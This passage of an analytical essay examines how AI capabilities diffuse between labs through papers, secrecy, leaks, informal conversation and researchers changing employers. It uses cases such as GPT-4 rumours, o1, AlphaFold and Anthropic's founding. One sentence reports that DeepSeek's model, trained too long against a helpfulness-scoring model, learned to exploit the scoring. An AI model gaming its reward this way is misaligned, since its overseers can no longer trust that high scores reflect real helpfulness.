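The reproductions matched DeepSeek's smaller run but scored far below R1-Zero. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the base model rather than any secret in the reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek itself scored only 47 with the smaller model. Developers usually say much less about how they build base models. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model already generated passages questioning its own working before any reinforcement learning. They also suspect that the makers of Qwen's mathematics models included questions with answers in the pretraining text. If so,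 the groups that started from Qwen benefited from data preparation that no paper had explained.

Some projects scored above 70, but Zhang and colleagues show that they did so by training on answers written by R1. This method, distillation, is a separate channel and required access to R1 as well as the report.

### Leading labs publish less, other developers publish more

Cottier thought it 70% likely that the top three developers would become more secretive, and they soon did. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test scores and discussed safety, but withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Google had published the transformer in 2017, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had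 made its internal review stricter.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on what they disclose, shows the same trend. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The researchers changed the criteria and added companies in 2025, so the fall probably overstates how much any one developer changed. The index also covers information of little use to a follower, such as how customers use a model. But developers were especially secretive about training data and compute, information that would be very useful to a follower.

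Several Chinese developers publish the kind of detail that OpenAI now withholds. The fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists how many questions DeepSeek used in each subject, describes the training software, and reports failures as well as successes. For example, training for too long against a second model that scored helpfulness taught the main model to exploit the scoring. ByteDance helped release the code and questions for *DAPO*. Zhang and colleagues list 16 public datasets from Tencent, ByteDance, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others for this kind of reinforcement learning.

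Frontier labs can also read published papers, reports and code, and they have more compute than other developers to test the methods described. A frontier lab that stops publishing but keeps reading learns other developers' methods without revealing its own. Open publication by developers behind the frontier therefore doesn't necessarily help them catch up.

### What a lab gains and loses by not publishing

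Publication mainly saves other developers time. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its related work on scaling, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discoveries, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI and DeepMind delayed publication long enough to matter, holding back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and the Gopher paper for about nine. Both seem to have done this partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

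A lab that keeps its research secret becomes less appealing to researchers, who build their reputations on published work. Some will accept more money instead of publishing, but others will leave. The lab also loses credit for a discovery if a rival publishes it first.

The lab also loses the benefit of outside checking. Besides the flaws in GRPO, Liu and colleagues found that every public implementation of PPO they examined divided by the length of the answer, although the formula for PPO does not. The error predated GRPO, and they could find it only because the code was public. Similar errors can remain in a secret training program for years if the lab's own staff miss them. Secrecy about data also makes models harder to study. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, reports difficulty explaining some of R1's behaviour without knowing what DeepSeek had trained it on.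 Anyone trying to find out why a model is deceptive or dangerous would face the same difficulty.

A lab can keep some of these benefits by publishing late, or by publishing safety findings without the full recipe. But a method one lab withholds can still spread if other labs know it. Suppose five labs discover a technique and each has an 80% chance of keeping it secret. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it secret is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. Secrecy delays the spread most when only one lab has the technique and the others are not close to finding it.

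Even then, followers can often piece a method together. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which published datasets, software, smaller models and partial methods gradually make a closed model easier to replicate, though none of them alone reveals how the model was built. To stop this, many developers would have to withhold fairly ordinary work.

The leading labs could achieve more by coordinating than one lab could by acting alone, but Cottier estimated only a 20% chance that well-prepared private talks would persuade the top developers to publish one fewer major insight a year. By a major insight he meant something like DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing model size against training text, which cut the compute needed to match GPT-3's performance by about two-thirds. Governments have limited power to help because export controls generally exempt published research.

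### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it makes misuse easier. The answer depends on whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, and whether they can understand and apply it. It also depends on whether a good countermeasure exists, how hard it is to find, and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it.

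Computer security experts often favour disclosing software flaws because the maker of a program, once it knows about a flaw, can usually write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the harms from publishing their own work will be as easy to fix. If someone publishes a better way to imitate voices, for instance, no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

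One argument against secrecy is that it can hurt defenders more than attackers. A hostile state may be able to steal an unpublished method or hire someone who knows it, while a hospital's security team or a university laboratory can do neither. This is a good argument for publishing methods that capable attackers already have or will have soon. It is much weaker for methods that would help attackers who depend on published work, such as amateurs trying to make a biological weapon, because secrecy may stop them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that in some fields, including biotechnology, attackers may have the advantage even when defenders have the stronger model.

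A general training method such as GRPO is harder to judge than a voice-imitation tool because it can't be used for an attack by itself, it improves models for both attackers and defenders, and its worst uses may be several steps and several years away. Shevlane and Dafoe's test works best for research with a foreseeable misuse, but the methods that most help followers catch up often have no such misuse. For these methods, it is more useful for a lab to estimate how soon others would find them and whether defenders could do anything valuable in the meantime. If others would need about six months, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, withholding the method could give defenders time to fix software flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

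## Announcements, talks, podcasts and conversation

A lab that stops publishing its methods still announces products, and its staff still give talks, appear on podcasts and have friends at other labs. Informal disclosure is the sharing of know-how in these ways, without a document meant to teach it. A product launch shows rivals that such a product can be built. Talks, podcasts, social media posts and job advertisements may hint publicly at how it works, as when a lab advertises for specialists in a particular technique. Private conversations between staff at rival labs can convey more, because the listener can ask questions.

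### Knowing that it can be done

Simple arithmetic shows why an existence proof keeps a team trying. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that a method can work at all, and a 20% chance that any one attempt will succeed if it can. After five failures, the team should put the chance that the method can work at only about 25%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^5}{0.5 \times 0.8^5 + 0.5} \approx 0.25$$

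When a team's attempts at a technique fail, many managers would move the staff to another project. If the team knows that a rival has already succeeded, it has no reason to lower its estimate of the chance that the technique works, and will look for its own mistakes instead. It may still be wasting its time, because the rival may have had more compute or better data.

When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it disclosed the basic idea but hid the model's full reasoning from users. It also didn't describe its training data or how it had scored the model's attempts, so followers had to work these out for themselves. DeepSeek and Alibaba previewed reasoning models that November, and Google did so in December. Some followers also used much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, against perhaps 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>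 for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

At the end of November 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-prediction contest by a wide margin. On 15 July 2021 a team led from the University of Washington published its own system, RoseTTAFold, and DeepMind published its full method the same day. Until then, according to Epoch AI, outsiders knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. They knew that a single network went from a set of related protein sequences to a three-dimensional shape, that it used attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and that its final stage handled rotations of the protein consistently. The academic team had to devise the detailed architecture, the training objective and the training methods itself. It trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, using about half of AlphaFold 2's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. RoseTTAFold was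 still ten points less accurate. That gap is a rough upper limit on how much DeepMind's unpublished details improved accuracy, since the difference in compute may explain some of it.

OpenAI and DeepMind each disclosed the central idea along with the result, so neither case can show how far followers would have got from the result alone.

The followers may also have been about to succeed anyway. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, seven months before o1 appeared. The University of Washington team had worked on protein structure for many years and came second in the contest that AlphaFold 2 won. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1-style reasoning within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed, because two weeks is too short to start from nothing.

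On the other hand, DeepSeek's first results with GRPO were modest, and it applied the method to its largest model only later. The o1 launch may have changed how much compute labs would risk on an idea they were already exploring. The cluster of releases that followed fits this explanation, but it also fits the explanation that several labs had by then trained base models strong enough for the method to work. Knowing when each lab began its project would help settle the question, but the labs have not published those dates. Since DeepSeek already had the algorithm, the o1 launch probably saved it months rather than years.

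### The GPT-4 reports

The design of GPT-4 became public in 2023 through a series of hints, although OpenAI had refused to describe it. Two months before the model's release in March, Patel (2023) offered in *The AI Brick Wall* to tell paying readers which techniques it would use. On 19 June, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing search engine, hinted at the design.

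A day later George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, said outright in a Latent Space podcast interview (*Commoditizing the Petaflop*) that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture model with 220 billion weights in each part. Soumith Chintala, who worked at Meta and had co-founded the widely used AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same. He guessed that such information "is passed around but no one wants to say it out loud", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

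A mixture of experts is a model that contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network that sends each word fragment to only a few of them. The model can therefore hold far more weights than it uses at once. In July 2023, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave a fuller description of GPT-4, which soon circulated outside the paywall. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion weights each and used two at a time, and OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion word fragments for around $63 million.

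The two accounts give almost the same total, nearly 1.8 trillion weights (8 × 220 billion and 16 × 111 billion), but different numbers of experts. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024). The name on his slide was only "GPT-MoE", but Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted that an Nvidia research manager and former OpenAI intern then wrote of "GPT-4-1.8T". OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the figure. The size and general design therefore have fairly good support, unless Nvidia's staff were repeating the same rumour. The number of experts, the training data and the cost still rest on unnamed sources.

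A competitor would have learned from this that OpenAI had relied on a mixture of experts for its most expensive model. The idea itself was about 30 years old, and Google had already published a large language model of this type.

Patel and Wong also explained why it would do so. For each word fragment it writes, a model must read every weight it uses from memory. They calculated that a server with eight H100 chips could do this quickly enough for a live user only if the model used fewer than about 300 billion of its main weights per fragment. An ordinary model of 1.8 trillion weights uses all of them for every fragment, which is far over this limit, while two experts of 111 billion weights each use only 222 billion. A rival planning a very large model could have learned from this that serving customers, more than training, would limit what it could afford to build.

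It is hard to show that any rival acted on the reports. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts in December 2023, but it could have taken the design from published papers. Meta is a more informative case. Chintala had apparently heard the rumour by June 2023, yet the largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, was not a mixture of experts. Meta said it had preferred the ordinary design because training was more stable. It adopted a mixture of experts only with Llama 4 in 2025. Hotz had said that anyone could match GPT-4 by spending eight times the money, but Meta had the money and still saw a technical risk, which the rumour did not reduce.

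### Why rival engineers help each other

Private exchange between competitors can benefit both employers, even though it looks like disloyalty. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied 11 American companies that ran steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. He chose the four largest, six others at random, and one, Quanex, that interviewees had described as unusual. Managers at every company except Quanex said they routinely traded private know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a rival's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

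An engineer with a problem would telephone someone he had met at a conference. That person would refuse if the information was vital to his company, but would help if it was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to know something valuable in future. Nobody kept a record of these exchanges, but people felt a strong duty to return the favour. Collins had found that nearly all the laser laboratories similarly preferred to share information with those who had something to offer in return.

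Von Hippel explained the trade as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Suppose two companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. *R* is what a piece earns a company when both have it, and Δ*R* is the extra it earns when the rival lacks it. The last two columns use invented values, with *R* set at 10.

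| What happens | Value to the first company | If Δ*R* is 3 | If Δ*R* is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It withholds, the rival shares | 2*R* + Δ*R* | 23 | 35 |
| Both share | 2*R* | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | *R* + Δ*R* | 13 | 25 |
| It shares, the rival withholds | *R* | 10 | 10 |

When Δ*R* is smaller than *R*, regular trading leaves both companies better off than secrecy (20 against 13). A company that cheats gets 23 once and then loses a useful contact. When Δ*R* is larger than *R*, both do better by keeping quiet.

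Von Hippel thought that Δ*R* was usually small, because most know-how is not vital and any competent company could develop it with some time and money. He gave the example of an aerospace engineer who was struggling to make a part from a new composite material. A colleague at a rival company told him which mould design and temperatures had worked. The engineer's company was already making the part, but with a lot of waste, and could have solved the problem alone.

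Aerospace engineers said that this kind of help stopped when an important government contract was coming up and resumed after the award. For those few months, rivals had no time to develop the know-how themselves, so the same know-how was worth much more to a firm that kept it exclusive.

Individual engineers sometimes misjudge these values. Only one minimill could roll a particular steel shape, and it earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

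The study is small and relies on what managers said about their own companies. Von Hippel presented it as proof that such trading exists, not as a measure of how common it is. His less systematic interviews suggested that trading was widespread in aerospace but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals.

### Conversation among AI researchers

If AI researchers behave like these engineers, they will talk freely about software faults, unstable training runs and ways to keep chips busy, because any strong lab could solve such problems within weeks, but they will say little about a method like o1's before its launch. This selective sharing may be one reason managers in the Yale survey rated conversation with a rival's employees lowest on average among the seven ways to learn.

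AI researchers have opportunities to talk to each other. A 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, excerpted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, says that researchers from rival labs have lived in the same group houses in San Francisco, where they discussed papers that might contain clues to the next breakthrough. It also says that candidates Meta was trying to recruit compared gossip in private. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister and co-founder, Daniela, lived in one such house in 2016, and the tension between the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic began there, according to To Vima.

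Know-how can also spread through job interviews. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. Candidates have a reason to appear knowledgeable, and their current employer gets nothing in return for what they reveal. Von Hippel raised the possibility that engineers trade know-how partly to make themselves attractive to other employers, but he thought this motive would also restrain them, since employers don't want to hire someone who betrays secrets.

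Conversation of this kind probably helps labs near the frontier more than distant followers. A researcher at a leading lab has something to offer in return, and often lives in the same city as the people worth asking. Von Hippel suggested that companies might form informal clubs, with American chip makers, for example, trading know-how with one another but not with foreign ones.

Know-how can still leak out of a club, because nobody can control what a recipient later tells someone else. A trader who acts quickly can even profit from passing on what others have said while it is still news. Two labs deciding whether to trade a method also have little reason to consider the harm to everyone else if it reaches a careless developer, so the exchange can be rational for both and still make a catastrophe more likely.

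The evidence for all this is very thin. The accounts of shared houses show that rivals meet and talk about research, but none traces a particular technique from one lab to another. Chintala's remark about GPT-4 is unusually direct, but it concerns only one fact about one model. Most private exchanges leave no record, and the hints that become public may not be representative. Von Hippel could ask steel managers about trading know-how because their companies approved of it, whereas AI researchers who admitted to it would risk their jobs. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, October 2026) reports one case of enforcement.

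### Why talk is hard to restrict

Some of the most useful information takes one sentence to convey. Suppose a follower has ten possible research directions, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. If a friend names the right one, the follower needs only one month. Ruling out one dead end lowers the average only to five months, so one negative result is usually worth much less than one correct direction. The exception is when the negative result concerns a very expensive experiment that the follower was about to run.

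Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warns of secrets heard at parties and gives a historical example of a secret that was kept. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a nuclear reactor. The result would have fitted into one line of a letter, but colleagues persuaded him not to publish it. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then measured graphite's absorption incorrectly and concluded that it would not work, and the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner considers this mistake decisive. Some historians doubt that it was, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised that impurities had caused the error.

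Filters on documents and network traffic cannot stop staff from sharing secrets in conversation, so a lab can only limit what staff may say and how many of them know each secret. Aschenbrenner thinks perhaps dozens of people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough, while a larger number need the basic idea. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of telling a rival in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 26% for 30 people and 95% for 300. Limiting access therefore protects the details much better than the basic idea, which is also the easiest part to pass on in conversation.

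Quantitative trading firms show that secrecy of this kind is possible. They keep their secrets even though, as people have told Aschenbrenner, an hour's conversation with a competitor would destroy their firm's advantage. But trading firms don't need to show customers what their methods can do, whereas an AI lab that sells access to a model reveals the model's abilities to everyone, including its rivals.

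Strict rules on speech also do more harm at an AI lab than elsewhere. Maria Curi points out in the Axios newsletter *AI's rebellion phase* (2026) that many leading labs began as research groups that prized openness, and that they depend on scarce scientists who are outspoken in public. These scientists may leave a lab that silences them. The same rules could deter an employee from warning outsiders about a dangerous model, unless the lab clearly exempts such warnings.

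A lab can withhold an existence proof only by keeping the result itself secret. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. During that time, rivals had less reason to bet on the method. If a lab builds a dangerous model and publicly explains why it won't release it, it tells every follower that the capability is achievable. If it instead informs only a government, in confidence, the hospitals, software companies and researchers who would have to prepare defences might not know that they need to start.

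## Researchers who change employers

Researchers who leave a frontier lab take what they remember with them, even without any files, including which experiments failed and why. Their new employer can keep asking them questions, whereas readers of a paper have only the text. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the researchers whom labs most want can tell which ideas are worth trying, have run very large experiments and can persuade other scientists to join them.

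A researcher who remembers many failed ideas can save a new employer a lot of time. In the earlier example, a follower with ten research directions to test needs 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. If a new colleague has already seen six of the others fail, four remain and the average falls to 2.5 months. The colleague can save this time without knowing which direction works. But there is no saving if the ideas failed only because of faults in the old lab's software.

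### One researcher, a team or a new lab

A researcher who moves to a rival lab can change what it tries next, but has only part of the old lab's knowledge. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, but he left Google for OpenAI in June 2026.

When a researcher changes employers, know-how can also spread before it is published. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), credits Igor Babuschkin with work on the project's software library. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a study of how today's leading AI systems came about, reports that he moved to OpenAI in November 2020. DeepMind finished Gopher the next month and published nothing about it for another year. Neither paper suggests that Babuschkin told OpenAI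 anything confidential, but for that year OpenAI employed someone who had worked on a rival's unannounced model. He later returned to DeepMind and then co-founded xAI.

Colleagues who move together can bring complementary skills and already know how to work with one another. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Nvidia hired the whole team behind the start-up Essential AI at about the same time.

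Founders who leave to start a lab have to find their own money, chips and data, so they take longer to produce a strong model. But they also create another developer that decides for itself how careful to be. Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind and Meta. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several of the people who had led the post-training of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to launch the start-up Discovery Loop.

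### How many researchers move, and where

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

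Zeki also found that 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialised in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of its joiners. These are shares of each group, so DeepMind could have gained specialists overall, although Nolan describes the difference as a net loss. With two joiners for each leaver, DeepMind would gain about 31 of these specialists for every 100 departures and lose about 19. It could still lose know-how if the leavers had more experience than the joiners. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind.

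Other counts give very different results. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published its own ratios of hires to departures, which appear in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*.

| Company | Hires per departure, Zeki | Hires per departure, SignalFire (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.18 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.07 |
| Google | About 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (whole company) |

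Zeki and SignalFire put the companies in the same order, but their figures for Anthropic differ eightfold. Zeki counted researchers and advanced engineers, while SignalFire counted engineers more broadly. The results also depend on what is counted as part of each company. SignalFire (2026) left Meta's AI division out of its later comparison of frontier labs because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately from the rest of Meta.

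Tallies of famous names are even less reliable. Keenable, a service that automatically compiles tables from press reports, produced two lists covering moves between labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. *The talent war runs one way* has 14 moves, and *frontier lab talent flows* has 51.

A lab's ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of how much know-how it is losing. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 200 people and the other 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20, but both have lost the same number of people who know their secrets. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because it has grown so fast. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

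High pay can quickly draw researchers to a rival lab, as Meta's 2025 hiring drive showed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, some reportedly worth $200 million to $500 million. Several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. Three members of Thinking Machines' founding group also returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, after about 15 months away. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left Thinking Machines that summer, reportedly also for OpenAI.

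### Whether hiring makes a firm more productive

These counts don't measure what the new employers learned. Two studies of the wider economy come closer by testing whether firms become more productive when they hire people with AI skills.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI-related keywords, which picked out about 1.2 million people, and traced these people's moves into 2,189 listed companies from nearly 16,000 previous employers. For each hiring company they calculated an "AI pool":

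$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI workers at employer } i}{\text{all workers at employer } i}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the company's AI hires that came from employer *i*. If three of its four hires came from a firm where 10% of staff worked on AI, and the fourth from a firm where 2% did, the pool is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%.

Wang and colleagues then compared companies' sales after adjusting for materials, capital and labour. A company whose pool was twice as large had about 0.35% higher sales from the same inputs. The effect is small, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce. They estimated that the benefit, relative to the size of the workforce involved, was two to three times that of hiring ordinary IT workers. This comparison is rough because the pool measures where a company's hires came from, not how many there were.

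Nearly all of the benefit came from hires whose previous employers had "flat" hierarchies or ran many quick product experiments. These hires had held broader jobs and received larger pay rises when they moved. Wang and colleagues conclude that such firms train generalists whose knowledge is easier to use elsewhere.

This may be true, but the measure of flatness is doubtful. It divides a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which is capped at 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a lab with 500 employees and five levels scores 100. The result may partly show that people hired from very large firms are more useful.

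Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A well-run company may attract people from AI-heavy firms and would have sold more even without them. The researchers tried to account for this with outside influences on hiring, such as differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements. The estimated benefit remained positive but grew so much that they relied only on its direction.

Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, studied people who moved from universities to companies. They identified about 2,000 of the most influential AI scientists, measured by citations within ten subfields, and about 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers in the United States. Listed companies that hired these people became 8 to 13% more productive, and the gains grew over time. The researchers attribute this partly to tacit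 knowledge not yet in textbooks.

Comparing each company with itself over time controls for fixed differences between companies, but a company may hire top graduates because it is already about to expand. The study's strongest causal test doesn't settle this, because it measures what happens after a company files its first AI patent, not after it hires someone.

Both studies support the general idea that AI know-how moves with people. Neither shows how much a frontier lab gains from hiring a rival's researcher, because both measure productivity only at listed American companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the workers studied probably used AI to improve ordinary businesses rather than to build frontier models.

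### How former OpenAI staff built Anthropic

Anthropic's founding is the clearest case of people taking frontier know-how with them when they leave a lab. In December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project. OpenAI said it supported the move. Fletcher and Khan name eight people in the founding group and say the group left because it disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety.

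Six of the eight founders had worked on GPT-3. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists what each contributor did, so readers can see which parts of the work the founders knew first-hand.

| Work on GPT-3 | People credited | Of these, Anthropic founders |
|---|---|---|
| Building the large models and training software | 7 | 3 (Amodei, Tom Brown, Ben Mann) |
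| Running the pretraining experiments | 4 | 3 (Amodei, Brown, Mann) |
| Collecting and filtering the training text | 2 | 1 (Mann) |
| Predicting gains from scale and using scaling laws to guide decisions | 2 | 2 (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish) |
| Making OpenAI's computer clusters run the largest models efficiently | 6 | None |

Amodei had also designed and led the whole project. The sixth founder, Jack Clark, had led the analysis of its social effects. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, lists other GPT-3 contributors who left in the same few months, including Tom Henighan and Amanda Askell.

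Outsiders who tried to replicate GPT-3, such as EleutherAI and Meta, knew its main settings only from the paper. Anthropic's founders had chosen those settings or worked with the people who did, so they knew why OpenAI had made each choice, which parts of the training software had caused trouble, and which alternatives their colleagues had tried. Before OpenAI trained a model that large, two of the founders, Kaplan and McCandlish, had predicted that performance would keep improving at that scale, so they didn't need GPT-3 to show them it was possible.

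Anthropic began with at least three people who had trained very large models, close to the four people Cottier thought could replicate GPT-3 with $10 million of compute. It also had two of the researchers who best understood how performance improves with scale. Raising money was probably a bigger obstacle for the company than learning how to train such models.

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI kept its code, data and chips. It also kept Alec Radford, who first showed that language models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and the six engineers who had tuned its clusters. Anthropic therefore had to write new software and hire or train people to run it at scale. The founders also had the published paper, like everyone else, so the case can't show how many months their unwritten knowledge saved.

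Other groups can't easily repeat this success. Few departures include both the leader of a frontier project and most of the people who ran its main experiments. Thinking Machines had a similar concentration of post-training expertise and an agreement from Nvidia to invest and supply computing infrastructure, but it still lost four co-founders in a year.

According to Fletcher and Khan, Anthropic's founding produced an independent programme of safety research but also intensified the commercial race that its founders had partly hoped to moderate. When a group leaves a lab it considers careless and starts its own, it adds another developer able to build frontier models.

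### Is this the most important lawful channel?

Mobility arguably ranks first because it conveys knowledge that other lawful channels leave out. Papers omit failed runs, and conversations are short. A new employee can spend months helping a team adapt a method to different chips and data, and can suggest causes for disappointing results. In most countries, a lab may hire that employee openly as long as the employee brings no trade secrets. In the Yale survey, managers in the industries that most resemble frontier AI rated hiring a rival's researchers the best way to learn about its processes.

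Fletcher and Khan add that the people involved form a small, dense network. They mapped about 60 prominent people and 40 organisations, and traced the staff of nearly every leading lab back to OpenAI and, before that, to Google Brain, a Google research group. Since they chose people who were already prominent in the field, a dense network is unsurprising. Some of the links are investments or joint research rather than jobs. The map shows how easily know-how could spread, but Fletcher and Khan didn't track any particular technique from one lab to another.

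There are three main objections to ranking mobility first.

Much of a researcher's skill depends on colleagues and equipment. A participant in the October 2020 workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared work on the scale of GPT-3 to a particle accelerator experiment, which needs teams with many kinds of expertise. The Gopher paper lists 39 people for nine tasks, including splitting the model across chips, saving its progress and preparing the data. The loss from a departure depends heavily on who leaves, since Babuschkin appears under only one of these tasks and Trevor Cai, an engineer, appears under eight.

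Meta's experience also suggests that a lab can hire excellent people without gaining all of their ability. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025, only months after its hiring drive. But layoffs can have many causes, and a reorganised team may still use what the new recruits taught it.

Know-how also becomes outdated. At the rate in the RAND study, a researcher who spends a year away from the frontier returns to a field that has become nearly three times as efficient. Recipes, such as particular settings and tricks, lose their value fastest. Tacit knowledge, such as the patience to look for the cause of an unstable training run or the sense that a result is too good to be true, should last much longer.

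Finally, many researchers move towards the frontier. In 2025, OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1, according to SignalFire figures in Fortune (2025). Hiring between leading labs makes them more alike but doesn't help followers catch up. Leaders also hire from followers and learn what the followers have discovered.

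This last objection is strong if the concern is which lab is ahead, but weaker if it is a dangerous capability. A lab that keeps a hazardous method secret loses control of it when an employee who knows it joins any rival, leading or not. 40% of DeepMind's recent leavers went somewhere other than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and a few of them started companies that are now trying to reach the frontier.

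Moves between the United States and China could matter more per person than moves within San Francisco, where rival researchers already meet and talk. The productivity studies don't cover these moves, since one looks at moves among American employers and the other follows only graduates who found work in the United States. Zeki found that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is among the companies gaining a larger share of AI hires in the Asia-Pacific region, but that finding doesn't separate people who left American labs from those who trained and worked only in China. A researcher who moved from an American lab to China would bring the same judgment as any other researcher who changes employers, though some of it might be less useful on different chips or with much less compute.

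### What pay and equity can do

Labs mostly try to keep people by paying them more, often in shares that employees receive over several years. Employees who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet received. If a researcher is due $10 million of shares a year for four years, leaving after the first year means giving up $30 million, so a rival has to offer at least that much to make up for the loss. This deters a poorly funded start-up, but not a company prepared to offer $200 million.

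Shares can also draw people away. Nolan reports that current and former DeepMind staff partly attribute the recent departures to the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Google can't offer this because it is already listed. Once employees of a newly listed company can sell their shares, however, they have less financial reason to stay and more money to start their own labs.

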